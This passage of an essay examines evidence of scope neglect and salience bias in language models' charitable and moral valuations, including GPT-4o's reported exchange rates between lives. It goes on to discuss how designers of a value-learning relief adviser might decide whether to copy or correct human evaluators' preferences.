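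Raiyan's evidence on side-by-side comparison is also less encouraging than he suggests. When models saw the appeals separately, they gave $2.94 for the child, Rokia, and $2.78 for the statistical victims. When they saw both and could divide $5 between them, they favoured Rokia by almost two to one, giving her $2.47 and a fund for the millions $1.28, and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes that comparison halves the effect, because the $2.94 for the child alone is close to an average of $2.85 in the combined condition. Splitting a budget is a different task from making a single gift, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the split gives no sign that comparison made the models care more about numbers.

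### What five dollars can do

In another of Raiyan's experiments, which varied the number of hungry children, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. He calls this psychophysical numbing and says that a rational agent's gifts would rise with the number of victims.

That standard doesn't fit a budget of $5. If $5 feeds a child for ten days, it does so whether one child is hungry or three million are, so a donor who adds up benefits has no reason to give more for the larger group. The number in need would matter if it showed that a problem was more neglected, or if a larger programme could feed each child more cheaply, but the prompts include no information about either. A flat response would therefore be reasonable. The fall is harder to defend, though part of it may have another cause. In the example Raiyan prints, the single child has a name and an age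 but the 100,000 children have neither, so the experiment changes how identifiable the children are as well as how many there are.

The number of people in need explained only 6% of the variation in gifts, and it had no effect on what some models, such as Qwen3-235B, gave. A better test would vary how many people the same $5 could help. If $5 could feed either 100 children or one child for the same length of time, a model that gave no more to feed the 100 would be making a clear mistake under any rule that gives weight to the number of people helped.

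A version with eight sick children comes closer to such a test, but has the same weakness. With full descriptions, the models gave an average of about $3.59 whether one child needed treatment or eight did. The prompt doesn't say what the treatment costs, and if eight treatments cost eight times as much, $5 buys the same amount of care in both cases. (There was no single-victim effect here. Describing the children raised gifts by 46 cents for the group and 26 cents for the single child.)

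### Vivid suffering with the numbers held constant

Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about salience. They tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They then added vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams, without changing the number of people or the available actions.

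The models became more willing to break the rule. The study also tested other changes to the dilemmas, and most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, vivid details raised support for breaking the rule by 10.5 points, so models and people respond in the same direction and by similar amounts. Letting the models reason first made little difference.

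However, the models don't respond to the same dilemmas as people do. For the six models that Sauter and Schirmer compare with people most closely, the rank correlation between the model's shifts and people's shifts ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. The correlation should be higher if a model had just absorbed the human reaction, although 20 dilemmas are too few for a precise estimate. The descriptions may also carry information, because screaming hostages are probably suffering more than hostages the reader knows nothing about. A model that takes this into account isn't necessarily biased. The case for bias would be stronger if the base version had already stated how badly the hostages were suffering.

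### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure directly how models trade some people's lives against others'. Their best-known result is that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life.

Nobody asked GPT-4o for these ratios. The researchers gave it pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people in different countries surviving an illness, and asked which it preferred. They put each pair in both orders, because models sometimes pick the first option whatever it says. From the choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, in much the same way as a reward model assigns scores. Then, for each kind of life, they fitted the curve

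U = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people, a is how steeply utility rises with the logarithm of that number, and b is the utility of one person.

The exchange rate follows from setting two curves equal. If the first group has a₁ and b₁ and the second has a₂ and b₂, then N₁ people in the first group are worth as much as N₂ in the second when

a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂.

Solving for N₁ gives

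N₁ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a₁) × N₂^(a₂/a₁).

Suppose both curves have a slope of 0.5 and the second group's b is higher by 1.15. Then e^(1.15/0.5) is about 10, so ten people in the first group are worth one in the second, however many people are involved. The ratio is very sensitive to the gap in b. Halving the gap would lower the ratio to about 3.2.

If the slopes differ, there is no single exchange rate between the groups. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.6 and the same intercept b, one person in the second group is worth one in the first, but 100 people in the second are worth about 251 in the first, and 10,000 are worth about 63,000. A headline such as "ten lives for one" therefore summarizes a ratio that changes with the number of people.

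On a logarithmic curve, saving a second person adds as much value as saving a second million. If GPT-4o applied such a curve to gambles, it would consider saving 1,000 people for certain as good as a coin toss between saving one person and saving a million. This would be extreme insensitivity to numbers, but the researchers chose the logarithm when they fitted the curve, so the formula alone isn't enough to show that GPT-4o values lives this way.

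The data could have contradicted the formula, because the first step estimates each outcome's utility without assuming any curve. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithm fits GPT-4o's utilities very closely. But they excluded any kind of person or entity whose mean squared error was above 0.05, so the exchange rates they present come only from cases that the curve fit well. A mean squared error of 0.05 means the curve typically misses by about 0.22 on a utility scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. If b were off by that much for one group and the slope were 0.5, the exchange rate would change by a factor of about 1.6.

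A close fit also doesn't rule out other curves. At 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, for example, a straight line in ln N accounts for about 99% of the variation in N raised to the power 0.1. The two curves differ noticeably only at much larger numbers. The utilities also come from choices, so they partly reflect how consistently GPT-4o picks one option over another. If a model always chose to save 2,000 people over 1,000, that comparison wouldn't show how much better it considered the larger number.

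### Saying who dies

The original question asks GPT-4o which of two states of the world it would prefer, without saying what happens to the people in the other option. If one option says that 600 Christians survive an illness and the other says that 500 Muslims do, GPT-4o could read them as two pieces of news, since nothing in the question implies that preferring one means letting the people in the other die.

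A reader reran the experiment with the released code and, in an online forum reply, reported results for a new wording that removed most of this ambiguity by specifying who would survive and who would die in each option. One atheist life was worth 5.9 Christian lives in the reader's run of the original wording and 1.4 with the new wording. The ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7.

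One of the researchers replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it does little to justify the headline. Most readers will take an exchange rate between lives to mean whom the model would let die, and the second wording is much closer to that question. The remaining ratios of 1.4 and 1.7 could reflect a real bias, noise, or some other feature of the prompt.

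Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options. These checks use correlations, which can stay high even if every gap between groups shrinks by the same proportion. So they are better evidence that the ranking of outcomes is stable than that the ratio is really ten to one. The size of the ratio matters more for a relief adviser, because one that valued one group's lives 1.4 times as highly as another's would occasionally make the wrong grant, while one that valued them ten times as highly would rarely help the second group.

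### Six models vote on clean water

Alexander and Kling tested six language models with the river-basin survey in which households would pay no more for a whole region than for their home area. They asked each model to advise a household of four on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. The questions combined three kinds of improvement, three areas, three household incomes and ten tax levels. Each model answered every question ten times, giving 16,200 votes in total.

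Presenting the models as advisers makes their mistakes easier to identify. A person who would pay less for more clean water may have unusual tastes or may not have read carefully, but neither explanation excuses an adviser. If one policy does everything another does and more, an adviser is wrong to tell the household to pay less for it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. In most cases, these answers don't show how much either model values the cleaner water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did better, but in five of eight comparisons they valued improving the whole region less than improving only the home area within it. Most of those differences could be due to chance. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope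 test that Alexander and Kling could score.

A pass requires only that the value not fall when the household gets more. The size of the response is much less impressive. These are estimates of how much a household on $75,000 should be willing to pay each year to raise water quality by one level, alongside the averages from the human survey:

| | Home area | Distant area of the same size | Whole region |
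|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| Human average | $316 | $165 | $300 |

The whole region is about 25 times as large as the home area, but both models' value estimates were only about 27% higher for the region. This implies a scope elasticity of about 0.07, compared with slightly below zero for the people surveyed. For the other two improvements, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were a little lower for the region than for the home area, but the differences were within the margin of error.

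An elasticity this low would normally suggest severe scope neglect, but distance makes it hard to interpret. A family can swim, fish and walk beside the water near its home, and may never visit most of the larger region. If the family cared only about nearby water, an adviser would be right to value the whole region no more highly than the home area, even though the region is 25 times as large.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5 valued the distant area at $462 on its own but added only $308 for about 24 areas outside the home one, or roughly $13 each. Some decline is reasonable, because a household that has already agreed to pay $1,155 has less left to spend, and many parts of the region may be farther away than the distant area in the survey. Still, a drop from $462 to $13 is steep. A clearer test would be to ask about one, five and twenty-five areas, all equally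 far from the household, and have the household pay from a fund set aside for clean water.

Alexander and Kling also note that the home-area and whole-region votes for households on $75,000 came a week apart, and that the developers may have updated the newest models in between. They add that a model could pass by applying a learned rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance, and that its training data may have included material about scope tests. A sound rule serves someone who relies on the model's advice better than an unsound intuition, but a rule learned for questions about water might fail on questions about lives.

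### Rating amounts alone and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that the way researchers ask about numbers has much larger effects. They asked ten models to rate, from −50 to 50, how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. Although the study is about money rather than lives, it tests whether a model's ratings scale with the amounts. The researchers don't claim that models feel anything.

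When a model rated each amount of money in a separate prompt, its ratings rose very slowly with the amount. Treating the rating as proportional to the amount raised to a power, the power was between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine models trained beyond text prediction. At a power of 0.2, winning £12 is rated only about 2.3 times as high as winning £0.20, although it is 60 times as much money. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt, the power rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so ratings became almost proportional to the money. Showing the models their own earlier ratings gave results in between.

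A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also gave sharply flattened ratings when it saw amounts one at a time, with an exponent of about 0.07. This is some of the better evidence for inheritance, because the model had not been trained on human feedback. But a pattern inherited from people isn't always an error. An extra pound usually matters less to someone who has just won ten, so flattened ratings of money can be accurate. It doesn't follow that the tenth person saved matters less than the first, because the tenth has as much to lose.

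The models' choices were also more sensible than their separate ratings. When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time if its expected value was higher, and at most 10% of the time if it was lower. A developer who inferred these models' priorities from separate ratings would therefore misjudge their choices. For a relief adviser, putting both proposals in the same prompt seems safer, though Raiyan's models still favoured Rokia when shown both appeals. Comparison may help more with amounts on a common scale than with a choice between a story and a statistic.

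### Testing the relief adviser

The two-programme example can help to separate inherited bias, prompt effects and considered judgement. Developers could ask the adviser to say how much better one programme is than the other, change one part of the request at a time, and compare the answers with what a plain sum of welfare implies:

| Change to the request | L's lead in total welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 200,000 |
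| Each large group has a million people instead of 500,000 | 1,200,000 |
| The million people helped by L appear as 500 communities of 2,000 | 200,000 |
| One child in a small community has a name and a photograph | 200,000 |
| The request states that people who are not helped stay at their present level | 200,000 |

The developers can use this test without accepting the plain sum, because the priority view also implies that the second change should favour L and that the last three should make no difference. An adviser that ignored the doubling would show scope neglect, and one that moved towards S because of the photograph would show salience bias.

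To find the source of a mistake, the developers would need to repeat the test with several wordings and, if they have access, with the base model. If the photograph changes the answer in every wording and in the base model, the adviser probably learned the bias from human text. If it changes the answer only in the tuned model, later training is the more likely source. If the effect depends on the wording, correcting the prompt may be enough for this use, though the problem could return with a different prompt.

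Suppose instead that the adviser recommends S under every wording and explains that the people in the small communities are worse off. This could be a considered judgement, but a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. The developers can test the explanation by swapping the two populations' starting levels. If being worse off was the real reason, the adviser should now recommend L.

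## Whether to learn people's valuations as they are or correct them

Suppose the relief adviser has learned from its evaluators to value saving 200,000 lives only about 10% more than saving 2,000. If its designers leave this valuation alone, the adviser will spend very little extra to save the other 198,000 people. To correct it, they need a standard for what counts as an error, but they had hoped to get their standards from the evaluators.

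Some errors are easy to identify without asking anyone's opinion. In *Conversations on Ethics*, Voorhoeve (2009) discusses an example with Kahneman. A large majority of people who read a description of a woman called Linda judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No law of probability determines how much better it is to save 200,000 people than 2,000. Even the claim that it is better at all is an ethical one, and Taurek would reject it.

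### Where the standard could come from

The simplest policy is to accept what people choose. One reason to do so is that nobody elected the relief adviser's designers. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine notes that democrats typically think something has gone badly wrong when a government overrides the preferences of majorities or large minorities. On this policy, the adviser should copy people's scope neglect too.

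But people often don't have one set of preferences to copy. For example, the students who valued treatments for three diseases judged them differently when they saw all three together. Whoever writes the questionnaire decides which of these answers the adviser learns, so copying is less neutral than it sounds.

Harsanyi wanted to start from people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences". Under this approach, a flat valuation is an error if it comes from failing to take in the numbers, but it is kept if a careful and well-informed person would still hold it.

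Correcting people's valuations is difficult because someone has to decide which facts are relevant and which motives to remove. A photograph of a hungry girl and statistics about millions of hungry people are both information of a sort. A designer who shows evaluators the statistics but hides the photograph has already judged that the photograph shouldn't influence their valuations.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) takes idealisation much further. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky proposes that a future superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

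He uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is, muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Correcting scope neglect is a short-distance change if an evaluator readily agrees, when she sees both programmes, that she had overlooked the numbers. If she defends her flat valuation but is indignant at the grants it leads to, her wishes are muddled and count for less.

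On this view, numbers alone don't settle disagreements. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which could help a small group block a plan that would ruin its members.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a modern computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Even if enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist, it isn't clear why the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter's. Yudkowsky himself warns people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people are bad at it and too inclined to interfere. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but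 a relief adviser built by a company seems much closer to a person guessing at a friend's wishes.

Public deliberation lets people correct their own valuations. In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups and questions experts, answering the same survey before and after. Scope neglect should weaken, since someone will probably ask how many people each programme helps. If it persists after the discussion, the adviser should learn it. However, confident speakers can sway a group for reasons unrelated to their arguments, and most of the small groups will include no one from a remote valley whose people make up three in a thousand of the population.

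### A test for telling errors from values

Deliberation is also too slow to run on thousands of training comparisons. A cheaper test is to change how a choice is presented, without changing what is at stake, and see whether the evaluator's judgement survives. The designers could make three changes:

1. Show the options together.
2. Divide the same people into different groups.
3. Remind the evaluator how many people each option helps, and by how much.

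A judgement that disappears under these changes is probably an error, while one that survives has a better claim to be a value.

Scope neglect mostly disappears when the same choice is presented differently. Most students ranked the three treatments by lives saved when they saw them together, and restating war deaths as a daily number nearly removed the numbing. The students who still chose the smaller refugee camp when asked directly are a harder case. The designers would want to know whether those students would choose differently if the form named each camp's province instead of the camp, since that would mean their preference depends on a label.

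Salience fails the test too, because evaluators would have favoured a different village if the photographer had gone there, although the same people would have been hungry. Gifts to Rokia also shrank when donors saw the statistics beside her story. A preference for children from one's own country might well pass, because people who hold it can often give a reason for it. Anyone who wants the adviser to ignore nationality would then have to argue for that on ethical grounds.

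There is less reason to correct a priority for the worse off. An evaluator who picks Programme S because its recipients are at level 4 can see all the figures for both programmes, and merging the 200 communities into one province leaves everyone in them at level 4, so the reason for the choice still applies. The preference also doesn't seem to come from confusion. In a survey about inequality in wellbeing, people who had trouble with the questions showed almost no aversion to inequality, while the majority who found them clear or easy showed considerably more.

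A premium for rarity itself fails the second part of the test, because it depends on how geneticists divide up diseases. British support for treating rare diseases also fell when the treatment cost more. In 2004, NICE asked its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, whether to pay more to treat very rare diseases. Most members would do so on certain conditions, mainly that the disease was severe. A system should therefore learn the weight people give to severity separately from any weight they seem to give to rarity.

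The second change needs care, because some people value groups for their own sake. If someone wants a language to survive, the designers should redraw the district boundaries but leave the language and its speakers as they are. The test also can't detect a settled prejudice. An evaluator who despises a minority may go on despising it however the designers present the choice, so they need an ethical argument for excluding that preference.

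### Asking about one person first

Designers can also try to prevent scope neglect by changing the questions. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) asked donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, then had them decide how much to give for the whole group. According to their explanation, donors would otherwise offer about as much for one child as for twenty, but someone who has just offered $15 for one child feels inconsistent offering $15 for twenty, and so gives more. The method raised donations greatly, including in real fundraisers.

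Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, repeated the experiment twice and found smaller differences, of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations compared with 0.88 in the original. The 0.24 difference was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants in the replications also offered less for one child than for twenty when each person saw only one question. That casts doubt on the explanation, since donors who already respond to numbers could anchor on the low figure for one child.

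Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tried to make people more sensitive to numbers by asking about larger and larger groups, up to the full group. In four donation studies with 2,045 people in total, they found no evidence that offers for the full group rose with its size. Asking about one person first gave donations a single boost, and the longer sequence increased them further in three of the four studies.

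This is still useful for fundraisers, but it doesn't help a value-learning system much. If the method raises people's offers from $20 to $30 whether the group contains five children or a hundred, the system will learn that people are more generous than it thought, but nothing about how much the other 95 children matter. Maier and colleagues did find sensitivity to scope in a fifth study, with 537 people, which used contingent valuation instead of donations. But it appeared under every way of asking, so unit asking may not have been responsible.

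In three studies by Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023), 3,442 people acted as policymakers and allocated help to local aid projects, a task closer to an evaluator's job. In the first two studies, asking participants about one unit first reduced their motivation to help.

Even if unit asking worked reliably, it would be an odd way to discover someone's values, because the second answer partly reflects a wish to be consistent with the first, which may have been a guess. Showing two programmes side by side at least lets evaluators compare the numbers without committing to a price for one child.

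### Whether people can judge very large numbers

The three-part test doesn't settle whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one. Someone who would free Jones from the transmitter room no matter how many people are watching can pass the test, because they can see both options, don't care how the viewers are grouped, and know there are ten million of them. Supporters of full aggregation can reply that this person may know the number without grasping it.

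Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, sets out this debunking argument using a choice between two years of torture for one person and a minute of mild hangnail pain for each of a vast number of people. Many people have the intuition that no number of hangnails could be worse than the torture. The argument against trusting it is:

1. We can't adequately imagine very large numbers.
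2. To have reliable intuitions about this case, we must imagine them adequately.
3. So our intuitions about it are not reliable.

Pummer quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says of tens of billions of people that "these numbers are beyond intuition". Broome compares ethics with engineering, where people could judge by eye whether a log would bridge a stream but needed theory to span wide rivers with steel.

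*In defence of repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) uses similar reasoning to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of billions with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. *Revisionary intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) argues more generally that abstract, formal intuitions are often less open to bias than intuitions about concrete cases, and should usually take precedence.

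There are several accounts of what goes wrong. Huemer thinks that beyond some point all large numbers feel much the same, and that we underestimate how small amounts add up, as Figueredo (2021) explains in *Porque devemos desconfiar da intuição repugnante*. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson emphasises that we imagine large populations imprecisely. Suppose 10 billion people each have 99 units of welfare and a trillion people each have one. The totals are 990 billion and 1,000 billion, so anyone who underestimates the second population by just 2% will wrongly conclude that the first total is larger.

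Imprecision explains mistakes about close calls like this one, but the intuition about torture is that no number of hangnails could outweigh it. If the second population were 100 trillion, a person would have to underestimate it by about 99% to reverse the ranking. Huemer's explanation fits such cases better.

Some judgements against adding up don't involve large numbers. Temkin imagines creatures whose pains range from agony to a mosquito bite in a few small steps, much as a few shades can lead from one colour to a very different one. If each step makes the pain slightly milder and twice as long, seven levels lead from one year of agony to 64 years of mild discomfort, and 64 is easy to grasp. Norcross replies that a range with so few steps might run only from something like a broken leg to something like a sprained ankle, in which case it is unclear whether a day of the worst pain is worse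 than 64 days of the mildest. Figueredo doubts that we can imagine Temkin's creatures well enough to say whether they are possible.

In his own reply, Pummer grants that we can't imagine billions of hangnails and asks what we would think if we could. We can compare two years of torture with four years of hangnail pain, then with eight, 16 and so on up to 128. He argues that if some number of years of hangnail pain would seem worse than the torture, we should become less confident that the torture is worse as we approach that number. Many people's confidence doesn't fall, so they have reason to think they would still judge the torture worse at any number.

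But scope neglect would also produce steady confidence. Payments for the oil-pond birds stayed almost flat too, and that doesn't mean a billion birds are worth no more than 2,000. The tipping point could also be very far away. If a minute of torture were a million times as bad as a minute of hangnail pain, it would take two million years of hangnails to match the torture, so going from four years to 128 would still leave the total far short.

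Pummer also considers an extrapolation in the other direction. Ten thousand hangnails may seem worse than one second of torture, and 20,000 worse than two seconds. If that ratio held, about 630 billion hangnails would be worse than two years of torture. He replies that many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. Supporters of full aggregation have to treat this loss of confidence as a mistake, while Pummer treats it as evidence that more than the ratio matters. He leaves open how strong that evidence is compared with the arguments for adding up harms.

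Correcting for bias could strengthen the case against aggregation. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, notes that people who feel fine are also bad at imagining extreme suffering. If they underestimate the torture more than the number of hangnails, correcting both errors will make them more opposed to aggregation. He adds that scope-neglect studies compare different amounts of the same harm, so they provide little evidence about trading off a mild harm against a terrible one. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers evidence from contingent valuation and from people's reactions to death tolls and single victims, and finds the case for distrusting intuitions about large numbers unconvincing.

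The debunking argument can therefore reduce confidence in the judgement about Jones, but it doesn't show that adding is correct. A person who can't grasp ten million viewers also can't intuit that their enjoyment outweighs Jones's pain. The case for adding has to rest on theory, such as Harsanyi's theorem, whose premises are disputed.

Asking the public doesn't produce an agreed theory. When economists asked people about the two tyrannies in a questionnaire about incomes, most rejected both. They wouldn't sacrifice a poor person for small gains to many richer people, or give the poorest person absolute priority. These views conflict with the principles about transfers and copied populations described earlier, but only when the population is large enough (about 25 million people in the earlier example). A system that learns both judgements from villages can therefore show no inconsistency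 until it advises a country.

### Acting when the theories disagree

A system may have to recommend a grant before anyone settles which theory is right. For theories whose values can be compared, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method that treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather. The system gives each theory a probability, multiplies it by how much better one option is than another according to that theory, and adds up the results.

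Suppose the relief adviser is unsure whether to accept the plain sum or the priority view with square roots. The plain sum puts L ahead by 200,000 units of welfare. The square roots put S ahead by about 17,500, but in units of a different kind. If p is the probability that the plain sum is correct, the adviser should choose L when

p × 200,000 > (1 − p) × k × 17,500,

where k converts the second kind of unit into the first. One way to set k is to choose a welfare level at which a tiny gain matters equally under both theories. The result depends heavily on that level:

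| Level at which the theories agree | k | Probability of the plain sum needed to choose L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15% |
| 9 | 6 | 34% |
| 25 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 20 | 64% |

An adviser that considered the two theories equally likely would choose L in the first three rows and S in the last. Neither theory determines which row is right, so the problem of comparing scales between people recurs as a problem of comparing scales between theories. Maximin makes this problem worse, because if the adviser treated maximin's priority for the worst off as infinitely important, a 1% chance that maximin was correct would decide every grant.

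It is often more useful to look for an option that the theories agree on. The compromise programme M has a larger total than L or S, does better by square roots, and leaves the worst off at 6.5 instead of 4 or 6. Politicians may also find such a programme attractive because neither population ranks it last. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) found that German legislators in an experiment gave much more weight to people's least-favoured options than to their most-favoured ones when resolving conflicts.

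If the fund can't find a programme like M, the adviser can admit not knowing the answer. Yudkowsky wanted his imagined AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. At a fund like CERF, the adviser could tell the official who makes the final decision that L produces more total welfare, that S does more for people who are worse off, and that the choice depends on how much more a gain matters to someone at level 4 than to someone at level 9.
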